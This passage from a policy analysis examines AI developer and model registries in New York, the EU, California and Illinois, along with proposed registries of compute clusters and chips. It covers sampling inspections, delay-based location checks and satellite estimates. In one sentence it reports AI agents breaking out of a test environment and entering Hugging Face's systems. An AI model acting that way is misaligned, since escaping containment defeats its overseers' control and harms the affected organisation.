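Even so, most developers will probably register. Registering takes little paperwork, and a famous company that didn't register would almost certainly be discovered, because anyone can compare the published list with the news. Failing to register wouldn't reliably save a developer its share of the costs either, because DIGIT can recover that later.

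Out-of-date statements are a bigger concern. Suppose keeping a list of private owners current costs $20,000 a year in legal work, and there is a 2% chance that DIGIT notices a missing owner. The expected cost of a year of daily penalties is only 0.02 × $365,000 = $7,300, so a developer that considered only money would let the list go out of date. Adding the attorney general's $1 million penalty raises the expected cost to $27,300. That is enough to change the decision, but only if the developer believes the attorney general would sue over one missing name. The FDA has never imposed its much larger daily fine, which gives developers some reason to doubt that.

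The ban on operating without a current statement could be a stronger threat. The Act gives DIGIT no express power to suspend a model, but it preserves remedies under other laws. An older New York statute lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that persistently acts illegally. A judge would be unlikely to halt a widely used model over an outdated address, and somewhat more likely to do so if the developer refused to register at all. The drafting may make the ban harder to enforce, because the penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines.

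The way New York divides the scheme's costs may do more than the fines to keep developers from going unregistered. Suppose the scheme costs $6 million a year and twelve developers split the bill equally, at $500,000 each. If two stay out, the other ten pay $600,000 each, which gives them a reason to report the missing two. The statute calls for "pro rata" shares without specifying whether they are equal or based on revenue, but either way each absent developer raises everyone else's bill. Few duty registries give competitors any reason to look for gaps. Developers don't have the same incentive to report stale entries, because an error in one developer's list of owners doesn't change what the others pay.

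### Notifying models in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model whose training compute passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the New York figure. The notice is due without delay, and within two weeks, after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers usually reserve computing power for a large training run well in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training does.

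The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept any method of estimating compute that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, a margin three times as wide as in the 2024 proposal. A developer whose honest estimate was 8 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.04 × 10^25, crossing the threshold without notifying anybody.

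When a developer notifies the Commission of a model, it can contest the systemic-risk label by giving well-substantiated reasons why the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the category. The developer therefore has to disclose the model to seek an exemption, whereas the Commission's proposed changes to the EU's high-risk database would let developers exempt themselves without disclosure.

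If the Commission learns of a model that a developer should have reported but didn't, it can designate the model itself. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to candidates, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, such as the number of business users. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. New York has no equivalent panel. Its Act lets the public report safety incidents but provides no way to report a false or missing disclosure statement.

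The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting confidential business information. Because the list covers models, a customer or rival can look for a particular product on it. A model that has passed 10^25 operations can't go back below that threshold, so its entry stays correct on that point. But the Act doesn't require regular confirmation that a listed model is still on sale or still matches the notification. Developers must keep their technical documentation current. Those that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

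Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer for failing to answer or for giving incorrect or misleading answers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is about $300 million, more than 800 times what New York's daily penalties add up to in a year. Testing a model can expose a false description of what it does, but gives only indirect evidence of how much compute was used to train it.

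The EU list may have gaps for some time, because developers that put models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also applies only to models placed on the EU market, so it generally won't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. New York's list of companies is narrower, but it can include the developer of such a model, though it wouldn't identify the model.

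### Checks on accuracy in California and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's but creates no registry. Developers publish reports on their own websites and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Without a list of developers, outsiders have to work out for themselves which companies should be publishing.

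Both states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This probably protects a statement that was true when the developer published it but is now out of date. Neither law requires developers to keep superseded reports on a model online, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of its entries available. If a developer rewrote a report, only people who had saved the earlier version could tell what had changed.

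Sources disagree about how much checking California's law provides. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a scheme in which government bodies verify what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm Akerman similarly finds no clear mechanism yet, in California or New York, for verifying that a developer follows its own safety framework. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because officials can investigate once somebody gives them a reason, but such investigations mostly find errors that an insider or a journalist has already noticed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required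 independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

Illinois's SB 315 brings back audits, requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, and neither of the other two states requires them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a summary of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

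These audits test whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not whether its registry entries are accurate, though an auditor may notice that a published description of a model is out of date. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. In the American trade mark audits, by contrast, the registrar picks the entries to audit and decides whether the evidence is good enough.

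The October bill in New York would use examiners licensed by the state. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers. He pointed to an investigation in which outside researchers had limited access and only a few days. It examined AI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of the company Hugging Face. A licence wouldn't solve that problem unless it came with a right to see records, but the state could revoke the licence of an examiner who approved false reports.

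From January 2027, Illinois will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Carahsoft. New York has the same limit. Officials in the two states could compare their files to find incidents that a developer had reported to only one state.

### When a modified model counts as new

In New York and California, a developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Every report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other details (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments.

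Neither law defines a substantial modification. Each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. This lets a developer use criteria that suit its models, but it also lets one developer file a report for every update while another files one a year, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often models change.

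The EU's rule is clearer but can hide more. The Commission's guidelines treat everything that a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. Another company becomes responsible for a modified version only above the limit mentioned earlier, a third of the original training compute. Applied to a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the rules seem to work out as follows:

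| Change to the model | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer adds 5% more training | New report only if the developer's own criteria call for one | Same model, so no new notification |
| Another company adds 5% more training | The other company probably has no duty | The other company has no duty as provider of a new model |
| Another company adds 40% more training | Probably still no duty, as it used only 8 × 10^25 operations | The other company must notify the modified model |
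| Its developer trains a replacement from scratch at the same scale | New report | New notification |

None of these changes would alter the developer's disclosure statement in New York. The "probably" in the table reflects a mismatch between two definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that a model's compute includes the original training and any later modification. The modified version is therefore clearly a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute, and the second company used less than that.

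Because later training counts toward the total, repeated updates can turn a model into a frontier model. Suppose a model starts at 6 × 10^25 operations and each update adds 10^25. The fourth update brings it to exactly 10^26, and the fifth makes it a frontier model in New York and California, although the fifth may have changed it less than the second did. A developer that doesn't keep a running total could exceed the threshold without knowing, and an outsider would almost certainly not notice.

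All these compute rules are poor at catching small changes with large effects, such as the hacking exercises in the earlier example. A registry could handle them better by giving every released version its own identifier and date, which takes minutes, and requiring a full new description only when standard tests showed a marked change in what the model could do. This would depend on good tests, and a developer would have some reason to run them half-heartedly. But the identifiers would be useful even if the tests were poor, because an auditor or customer could at least tell which version a description referred to.

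### How a fixed threshold ages

The threshold of 10^26 becomes outdated in the two ways described earlier. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more models could cross it as investment grows. More efficient training also lets equally capable models stay below it.

A threshold meant to cover only the leading models should rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model that could do a certain kind of harm should fall as training gets more efficient. SB 53 contains both ideas. It calls for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier", but the legislature acknowledges in the opening findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this may need another law.

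By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, which is an unusually direct concern with accuracy. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify because their estimates can be far from the truth. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for listed companies with audited accounts.

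California's department can only recommend changes to the definition of a covered developer. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but the legislature replaced that power with the department's annual report, according to the California State Assembly. New York's office can also recommend changes in its annual reports, which start in 2028. The European Commission has more freedom because the AI Act lets it amend the 10^25 threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

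Frequent changes to the threshold would make the registry harder to use. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the list of models would shrink sharply even though the models themselves hadn't changed, much as NASA's AI inventory fell from 390 uses to 18. Recording each model's estimated compute and the date of the estimate would let readers recount the entries under any threshold. Developers don't have to report compute in New York's disclosure statement, so DIGIT will need other sources to determine whether an unregistered company should have registered.

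### Burden and confidentiality

The most common complaint about the state laws is that there are too many of them. Spangler reports that a White House official told Newsday conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. Levi and colleagues also describe an emerging patchwork of laws. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

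This objection seems weak for registration alone. New York's statement contains facts that any company's lawyers already have, and small developers don't file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute is generally wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

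The complaint is stronger if many states follow. A developer with 20 nearly identical statements in 20 portals would have to correct each one whenever a contact left, and would probably miss some. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Developers could file a single disclosure statement on the same platform, so that one correction reached every state.

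Confidentiality is a harder problem because New York's freedom of information law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but the exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements. The state might release the name of an investor with 6% of a private developer, unless the general exemptions for trade secrets or privacy applied. DIGIT could settle this before the first request arrives by announcing which fields it regards as public.

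Early notification in the EU is more sensitive, because it may concern a model that its developer hasn't announced. A leak would give competitors an idea of the developer's plans. The Commission has a legal duty to protect such information, and it could leave a model off the public list until release. But while the entry is secret, customers, rivals and researchers can't correct it, so the Commission's staff have to do all the checking.

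New York and California also let developers redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe and justify what it has removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An examiner with access to both versions could check whether the missing passages were trade secrets, but neither state has yet assigned anyone to do this routinely.

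## Registries of computing clusters and AI chips

New York's disclosure statements and the EU's notifications identify companies and models, but they give governments little information about who owns enough AI chips to train the next frontier model, or where the chips are. Researchers have proposed registries of compute (computing hardware and its capacity) to fill this gap, and in 2024 the United States came close to requiring regular reports on the largest clusters.

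### What the entries would contain

The most detailed proposed registries would list every AI chip by serial number, with its owner and location. A less detailed registry would list each cluster's site, owner and total capacity. Either could also record the dates, cluster and compute for each large training run.

Under the plan in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners would register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator and update the entry after every sale. They would also register data centres that contain no AI chips yet but could later. If the threshold for registering a data centre were 1 MW of power, enough for about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the registry would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites. The paper rates both registries as feasible within a year. Creating them that quickly may be possible, but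 keeping them accurate would take much more work, because owners resell chips, move them, add to clusters and replace chips that fail.

Colossus, a cluster in Tennessee, shows how quickly a registry entry can go out of date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) described it as the world's leading AI cluster in March 2025, when it belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 chips, double its size the previous September. Epoch AI now lists the owner as SpaceXAI and the user as Anthropic. An entry last updated in early 2025 would still have the right address, but the owner's name would be wrong.

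Epoch AI's list also shows Anthropic as the site's user next to figures for 2024, when xAI had just opened the site for its own models. A registry could avoid this confusion by keeping dated versions of each entry, as ClinicalTrials.gov does.

### Federal reporting rules since 2023

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule that would have made reporting routine (Federal Register, 2024).

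Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about any cluster above the threshold that they were acquiring or building, or planned to acquire or build within six months. They would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions and 14 days to fix an incomplete answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. These confirmations would have worked like the verification dates on ClinicalTrials.gov.

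BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two weeks of one person's time every quarter. This workload looks modest for companies that can afford such clusters, though McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would be a constant burden.

Weaknesses in the rule would have made companies' reports less accurate. Its definition of a reportable activity covered acquiring a cluster but not selling or closing one. Companies were asked in the introduction to report changes since their last filing, but under the rule's wording a company that had sold its only cluster could truthfully report no activity. The correction procedure dealt with incomplete answers but included no routine check for false ones, although the law behind the rule, the Defense Production Act, allows officials to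 inspect records and premises.

The threshold was also ambiguous. The rule covered clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, but it didn't specify the numerical precision of those operations. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the lower figure, but an owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that they didn't have to report.

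The rule was still a proposal when President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, which left the United States without a general requirement to report clusters. That same month, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to most countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that cloud providers could get higher caps if they met security standards and agreed to strict reporting. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, leaving earlier export controls in effect, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025).

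Commerce then drafted a replacement that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country. It withdrew the draft in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. The government still collects information about chips that need an export licence, but it has no comparable record of chips that stay in the United States.

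### How quickly a declaration falls behind

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI clusters doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. If an owner's capacity grows at that rate, then t months after a declaration its true capacity is 2^(t/9) times the declared figure. The last column of this table uses a faster rate, for reasons explained below:

| Time since declaration | True capacity ÷ declared, doubling every 9 months | True capacity ÷ declared, doubling every 7 months |
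|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| 12 months | 2.52 | 3.28 |

Just before renewal, a yearly declaration would show only about 40% of what the owner had, and a quarterly one 79%.

The latest estimate, dated 29 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter also doubles every nine months. If sales keep growing steadily and few old chips are retired, the total computing power in use will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. A registry entry in megawatts would therefore go out of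 date more slowly than one in operations per second.

The calculation assumes that each declaration is correct when filed, that clusters grow smoothly, and that owners report no changes between declarations. Real clusters grow in steps. For example, if xAI had declared Colossus on 1 January 2025 and then waited a year to update the entry, it would have been correct for about seven weeks and at most half the true figure after that.

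Outdated filings affect national totals less than individual entries. If owners filed yearly on dates spread evenly through the year, the total would be about 35% too low at any moment. With quarterly filing, it would be about 11% too low. A government could use the average growth rate to scale up the total, but it couldn't tell from that rate which owners had grown.

BIS's proposal to collect plans six months ahead would have helped, though projects that ran late would have inflated some entries. Another option is to require an update whenever capacity has grown by 25%. Capacity that doubles every nine months grows by that much about once a quarter, so the fastest-growing companies would file roughly as often as BIS wanted. A university whose cluster hadn't changed would only have to confirm its entry once a year.

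### Chip directories and random inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains the fullest early plan for a registry of individual chips. The plan is meant to let governments check that nobody is secretly training a model that breaks agreed rules. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, which requires knowing who owns them.

The directory would track chips from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, and an international group of governments could monitor production at each one. Companies would then account for the unfinished chips at every stage of cutting and packaging, and if any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its serial number to that owner, who would have to report any resale or damage.

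*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this chain of custody to accounting for nuclear material and rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term. The comparison is strongest at the factory, because once chips are in use, the registry depends on owners to report changes, as a trade mark register does.

Shavit would check the directory with the same inspections that look for forbidden training. An inspector would ask for a particular chip and confirm its serial number, which would show that the owner still had it. Companies that didn't want inspectors in their data centres could send the chip to a neutral site.

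A fairly small sample can test a very long list. Suppose a directory has a million entries, and 1% of the chips aren't where their entries say. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that all 300 are in the right place is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The result is almost the same for a list of ten million chips, but it depends much more on the error rate. If only 0.1% of the chips are missing, inspectors have a 26% chance of finding a missing one in 300 checks and would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

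This assumes that inspectors choose chips individually and at random from the whole list, that owners can't move a chip into place after learning of the choice, and that inspectors can recognise a forged serial number. Some of Nvidia's systems pack 72 chips into a rack, so four racks hold nearly as many chips as a sample of 300. But if the missing chips were removed in whole racks, checking four random racks would have only a 4% chance of including a missing rack.

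Finding one missing chip doesn't prove that anyone has broken the rules. If technicians replace faulty chips and are slow to report it, an honest owner could easily have errors in 1% of its entries. A check of 300 entries would find at least one error for 95% of such owners. Inspectors would need to estimate the error rate and look for a pattern, such as missing chips that all came from one delivery.

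Checking a sample of chips from the registry cannot reveal chips that were never registered. An owner with 10,000 chips who registered only 8,000 could pass every such check. Inspectors can partly address this by also choosing chips in the building and looking them up in the registry. That would reveal unregistered chips at a known site, but not a site that nobody had declared.

Shavit's own sample sizes are larger because he wanted inspectors to detect training runs as well as missing chips. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a trace of the model it was training. Shavit assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 of them a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10^25 operations within a month. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors.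 The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 in 2021.

Bigger training runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. For 20 million H100s and a run of 10^26 operations, Shavit's formula gives only about 15,000 inspections a year, which is work for 15 inspectors. These estimates depend on the chips already saving the traces. Shavit acknowledged that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips bought by 2023 lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible to upgrade or even find.

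*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry would be especially useful against developers who spread one training run over several locations. Splitting a run wastes some computing power, so these developers need more chips, and a registry covering most of the world's chips would be hard to avoid. The paper also notes that new training methods can combine different types of hardware. Developers could then use unregistered older chips to add to the capacity of registered ones, which makes Shavit's gap more serious.

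Even a perfect directory would not show how owners use their chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could produce signed measurements of how much computation they had done in a training run. A developer could submit these with its compute figure, providing evidence in place of an estimate. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes metering on the chip as the most technically ambitious kind of monitoring, so for now entries for training runs depend on developers' own records.

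### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Some chips could report their locations without a visit. In the method proposed by the researchers Brass and Aarne in 2024, a trusted server sends a chip a random question, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

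maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away and can't be in mainland China. Interfering with the signal can make the chip seem further away but not nearer. But the reply doesn't show which building the chip is in, and it proves the chip's location only if nobody has copied its secret key.

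Automatic location checks could keep one field of a registry, the chip's location, up to date without any effort from the owner. But a chip might fail to respond because it is broken, switched off or in storage, or because its owner has moved it somewhere forbidden. The registry could mark such chips "unconfirmed", much as clinical trial registries flag neglected trials, and send inspectors first to sites with many of them.

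The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would bring such checks into American law to stop companies smuggling AI chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism could use signals from the chip, declarations by companies or inspections, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

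These options would produce very different records. A company's declaration can go out of date like any other filing, while a signal is as recent as the last reply. Inspections fall somewhere in between, depending on how they are done. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner with enough warning could make sure everything was in place on the day, and the sampling calculation above would then be invalid.

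The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster said the company put nothing in writing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the claim some independent support, since it says the H100 already contains secure components that could be used for location checks. Only a large trial could show whether the method would work reliably on millions of chips.

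In mid-November 2026, Congress was considering whether to add three chip security bills, including this one, to the annual defence bill. Even if this bill passes, it won't create a national compute registry, because its requirement applies only to chips abroad. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

### Who uses rented chips

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI, for example, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A registry of cluster owners could therefore be completely accurate and still not show which company was about to train a frontier model.

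Cloud companies know who pays them, so a government could ask them to identify large customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large AI models. Like the quarterly reporting rule, this was still a proposal when President Biden left office.

Customer records have an advantage over most registry entries because a cloud company needs to know how many chips each customer used each month to send the bill. If a registrar took monthly totals from billing systems, nobody would have to remember to file an update, and a false total would have to go undetected in the company's financial audit. However, the bill may name a subsidiary or reseller instead of the company that controls the work.

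A registrar would also have to add up each customer's use across providers, because a developer could split a run among them. This would require a common identifier for each customer, as with grid requests in different states.

Checking every customer would be intrusive and mostly pointless, because nearly all of them use far too little computing power to train a frontier model. A threshold of, say, 1,000 chips rented at once would exempt almost all of them from checks. Providers could keep smaller customers' records for a few years in case an investigator needed them.

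### Sales, customs and electricity records

Sales records are probably the best outside records for finding missing entries. If chip makers reported each buyer and owners registered each purchase, a computer could flag any chip that appeared on only one of the two lists. To hide a new chip, the buyer would need the seller's help or a false name.

Outsiders have much less information to work with. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their published revenue and likely prices. For the Chinese company Huawei, it relies on other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. It puts Huawei's 2025 production at about 800,000 chips of its main AI series, while the Commerce Department estimated 200,000. Commerce may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which could explain some of the gap.

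Matching chip sales with operating clusters also requires allowing for the delay between sale and use. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million of these were running. The difference comes from an assumption that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. A registrar who ignored this delay would think that about a fifth of the chips sold were missing, so entries should have a status for chips awaiting installation.

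Customs records show where chips go after the sale. Epoch AI uses these records and data on China's own production to estimate that about 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. But smugglers lie on customs forms, so the entry for a smuggled chip would list the country where the buyer claimed to need it. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024, and Epoch AI describes investigations by several newspapers that found widespread evidence of smuggling.

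A large cluster's electricity use is hard to hide because it can match a city's. Utility meter readings could reveal an unregistered site, or show that a supposedly busy one was almost empty. But they give only a rough indication of a site's size. Epoch AI reports that average consumption at the data centres it tracks is typically 60–80% of capacity, so a site drawing 70 MW on average could have a capacity of about 88 to 117 MW. Meter readings also don't show whether the power is going to AI chips or other computers.

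### Epoch AI's cluster data

Epoch AI has tried to build a compute registry from public information, without any power to demand filings. Its first attempt was the dataset behind the paper by Pilz and colleagues, which relies mostly on company announcements, news reports and existing lists. It contained 825 systems in early 2025, but the researchers used only 470 in their analysis. They set aside:

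- 113 that were still planned;
- 99 that fell outside their definition, mostly because they were too small;
- 92 possible duplicates;
- 36 that were, or might have been, spread over more than one site;
- 15 whose existence was too uncertain.

More than a tenth of the entries may therefore have been repeats, mostly because different reports can describe the same cluster in different words. An official registry would avoid many repeats by giving each site a permanent number. Announcements were also vague about size, with one company advertising clusters of "more than 4,000" chips and another mentioning "thousands". Epoch AI expects most of the opening dates it recorded to be a few weeks to a few months late, because owners often wait before announcing a new cluster.

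Pilz and colleagues estimate that the data covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their estimates of coverage vary greatly:

| Group | Share of chips in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | about 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | about 12% |
| Google's own chips | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for China | about 2% |
| Meta (all chips) | 43% |
| Microsoft (all chips) | 20% |
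| Amazon's cloud business (all chips) | 10% |
| Apple (all chips) | 0% |

Companies choose which clusters to announce. They may publicise a huge new cluster to attract investors, but a medium-sized one is less newsworthy, and Google has little reason to publicise chips that it makes for itself. The dataset still had a match for about half of the 25 largest known training runs, so the biggest clusters are easier to find. Its national shares (75% for the United States and 15% for China) are also fairly close to later figures from customs data, which came from different sources and covered different dates.

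By early December 2026, Epoch AI had not updated this database for almost nine months, about as long as new capacity takes to double. Epoch AI has shifted much of its attention to a separate database of data centres, which uses satellite images and permits. As of 3 December 2026, it estimates that the data centre database covers 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

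AI data centres are easy to recognise from above because they need rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. It then works out the number of chips from this power and the type of chip the owner was probably buying at the time. At a Google site in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

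Most estimates are less exact. When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure, although the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of that size, because it had confused air-cooled condensers with cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling equipment.

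This level of accuracy would be enough to catch large errors in a registry but not small ones. A satellite image should reveal that a company had registered 100,000 chips but installed only 20,000, while understating capacity by 20% would be well within the margin of error. Satellite images also help with planned clusters, since they show whether anybody has cleared the land, put a roof on the building or stopped work, as happened at another part of the Wisconsin site in early 2025.

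Smaller sites are harder to find, and Epoch AI says that data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. It also often can't tell who is using a site or how much of it they are using. A registrar could ask the owner for this information and save its satellite budget for undeclared sites.

### Secrecy, cost and sovereignty

Companies have good reasons to keep details of their clusters private, and McKernon and colleagues left locations out of their proposed model registry in case of a leak. A compute registry has to include locations because inspectors need to know where to go, and satellite images already reveal many of the largest sites. The exact chip count, security arrangements and customer are more sensitive than the location. BIS's proposal would have kept companies' answers confidential, and a registry could publish national totals without naming companies.

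The cost of a registry depends mainly on the size of the smallest cluster it covers. Because five companies own most of the world's AI compute, a registry of the biggest clusters would need few filings, and the owners already track their chips as valuable property. A rule covering every data centre of 1 MW or more could involve tens of thousands of sites, including hospitals and universities with no interest in frontier AI. Shavit would exempt chips owned by individuals as long as they make up only a small share of the total. The same reasoning supports a high threshold for clusters, provided that sales records show when one buyer is making many small purchases.

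The most difficult objection concerns sovereignty. Countries may refuse to let foreign inspectors into data centres that also serve their armies and intelligence agencies. They may also fear, with some evidence, that others will use their declarations against them. Announcements of new Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions, as Pilz and colleagues recount, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a voluntary list of the world's fastest computers.

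Shavit replies that his system needs each country's continuing consent, as arms control treaties do. Russia let Americans inspect its missiles because it could inspect American ones. Sending chips to a neutral site would keep foreigners out of sensitive buildings, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious. This is a reasonable answer for countries that want an agreement, but it does little about a country that doesn't want to join. Governments could still use sales and customs records to estimate how many imported chips such a country had, but estimates of the chips it made itself would be much less certain.

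A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further. Owners would still own their chips but could use them only for permitted work in monitored facilities. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if monitors could secure them, while owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into a manageable number of shared sites. Having fewer sites and moving chips less often would make the registry much easier to keep accurate. But a small laboratory would have to give up physical control of its machines, and a government that objects to occasional inspections is unlikely to accept permanent monitoring.
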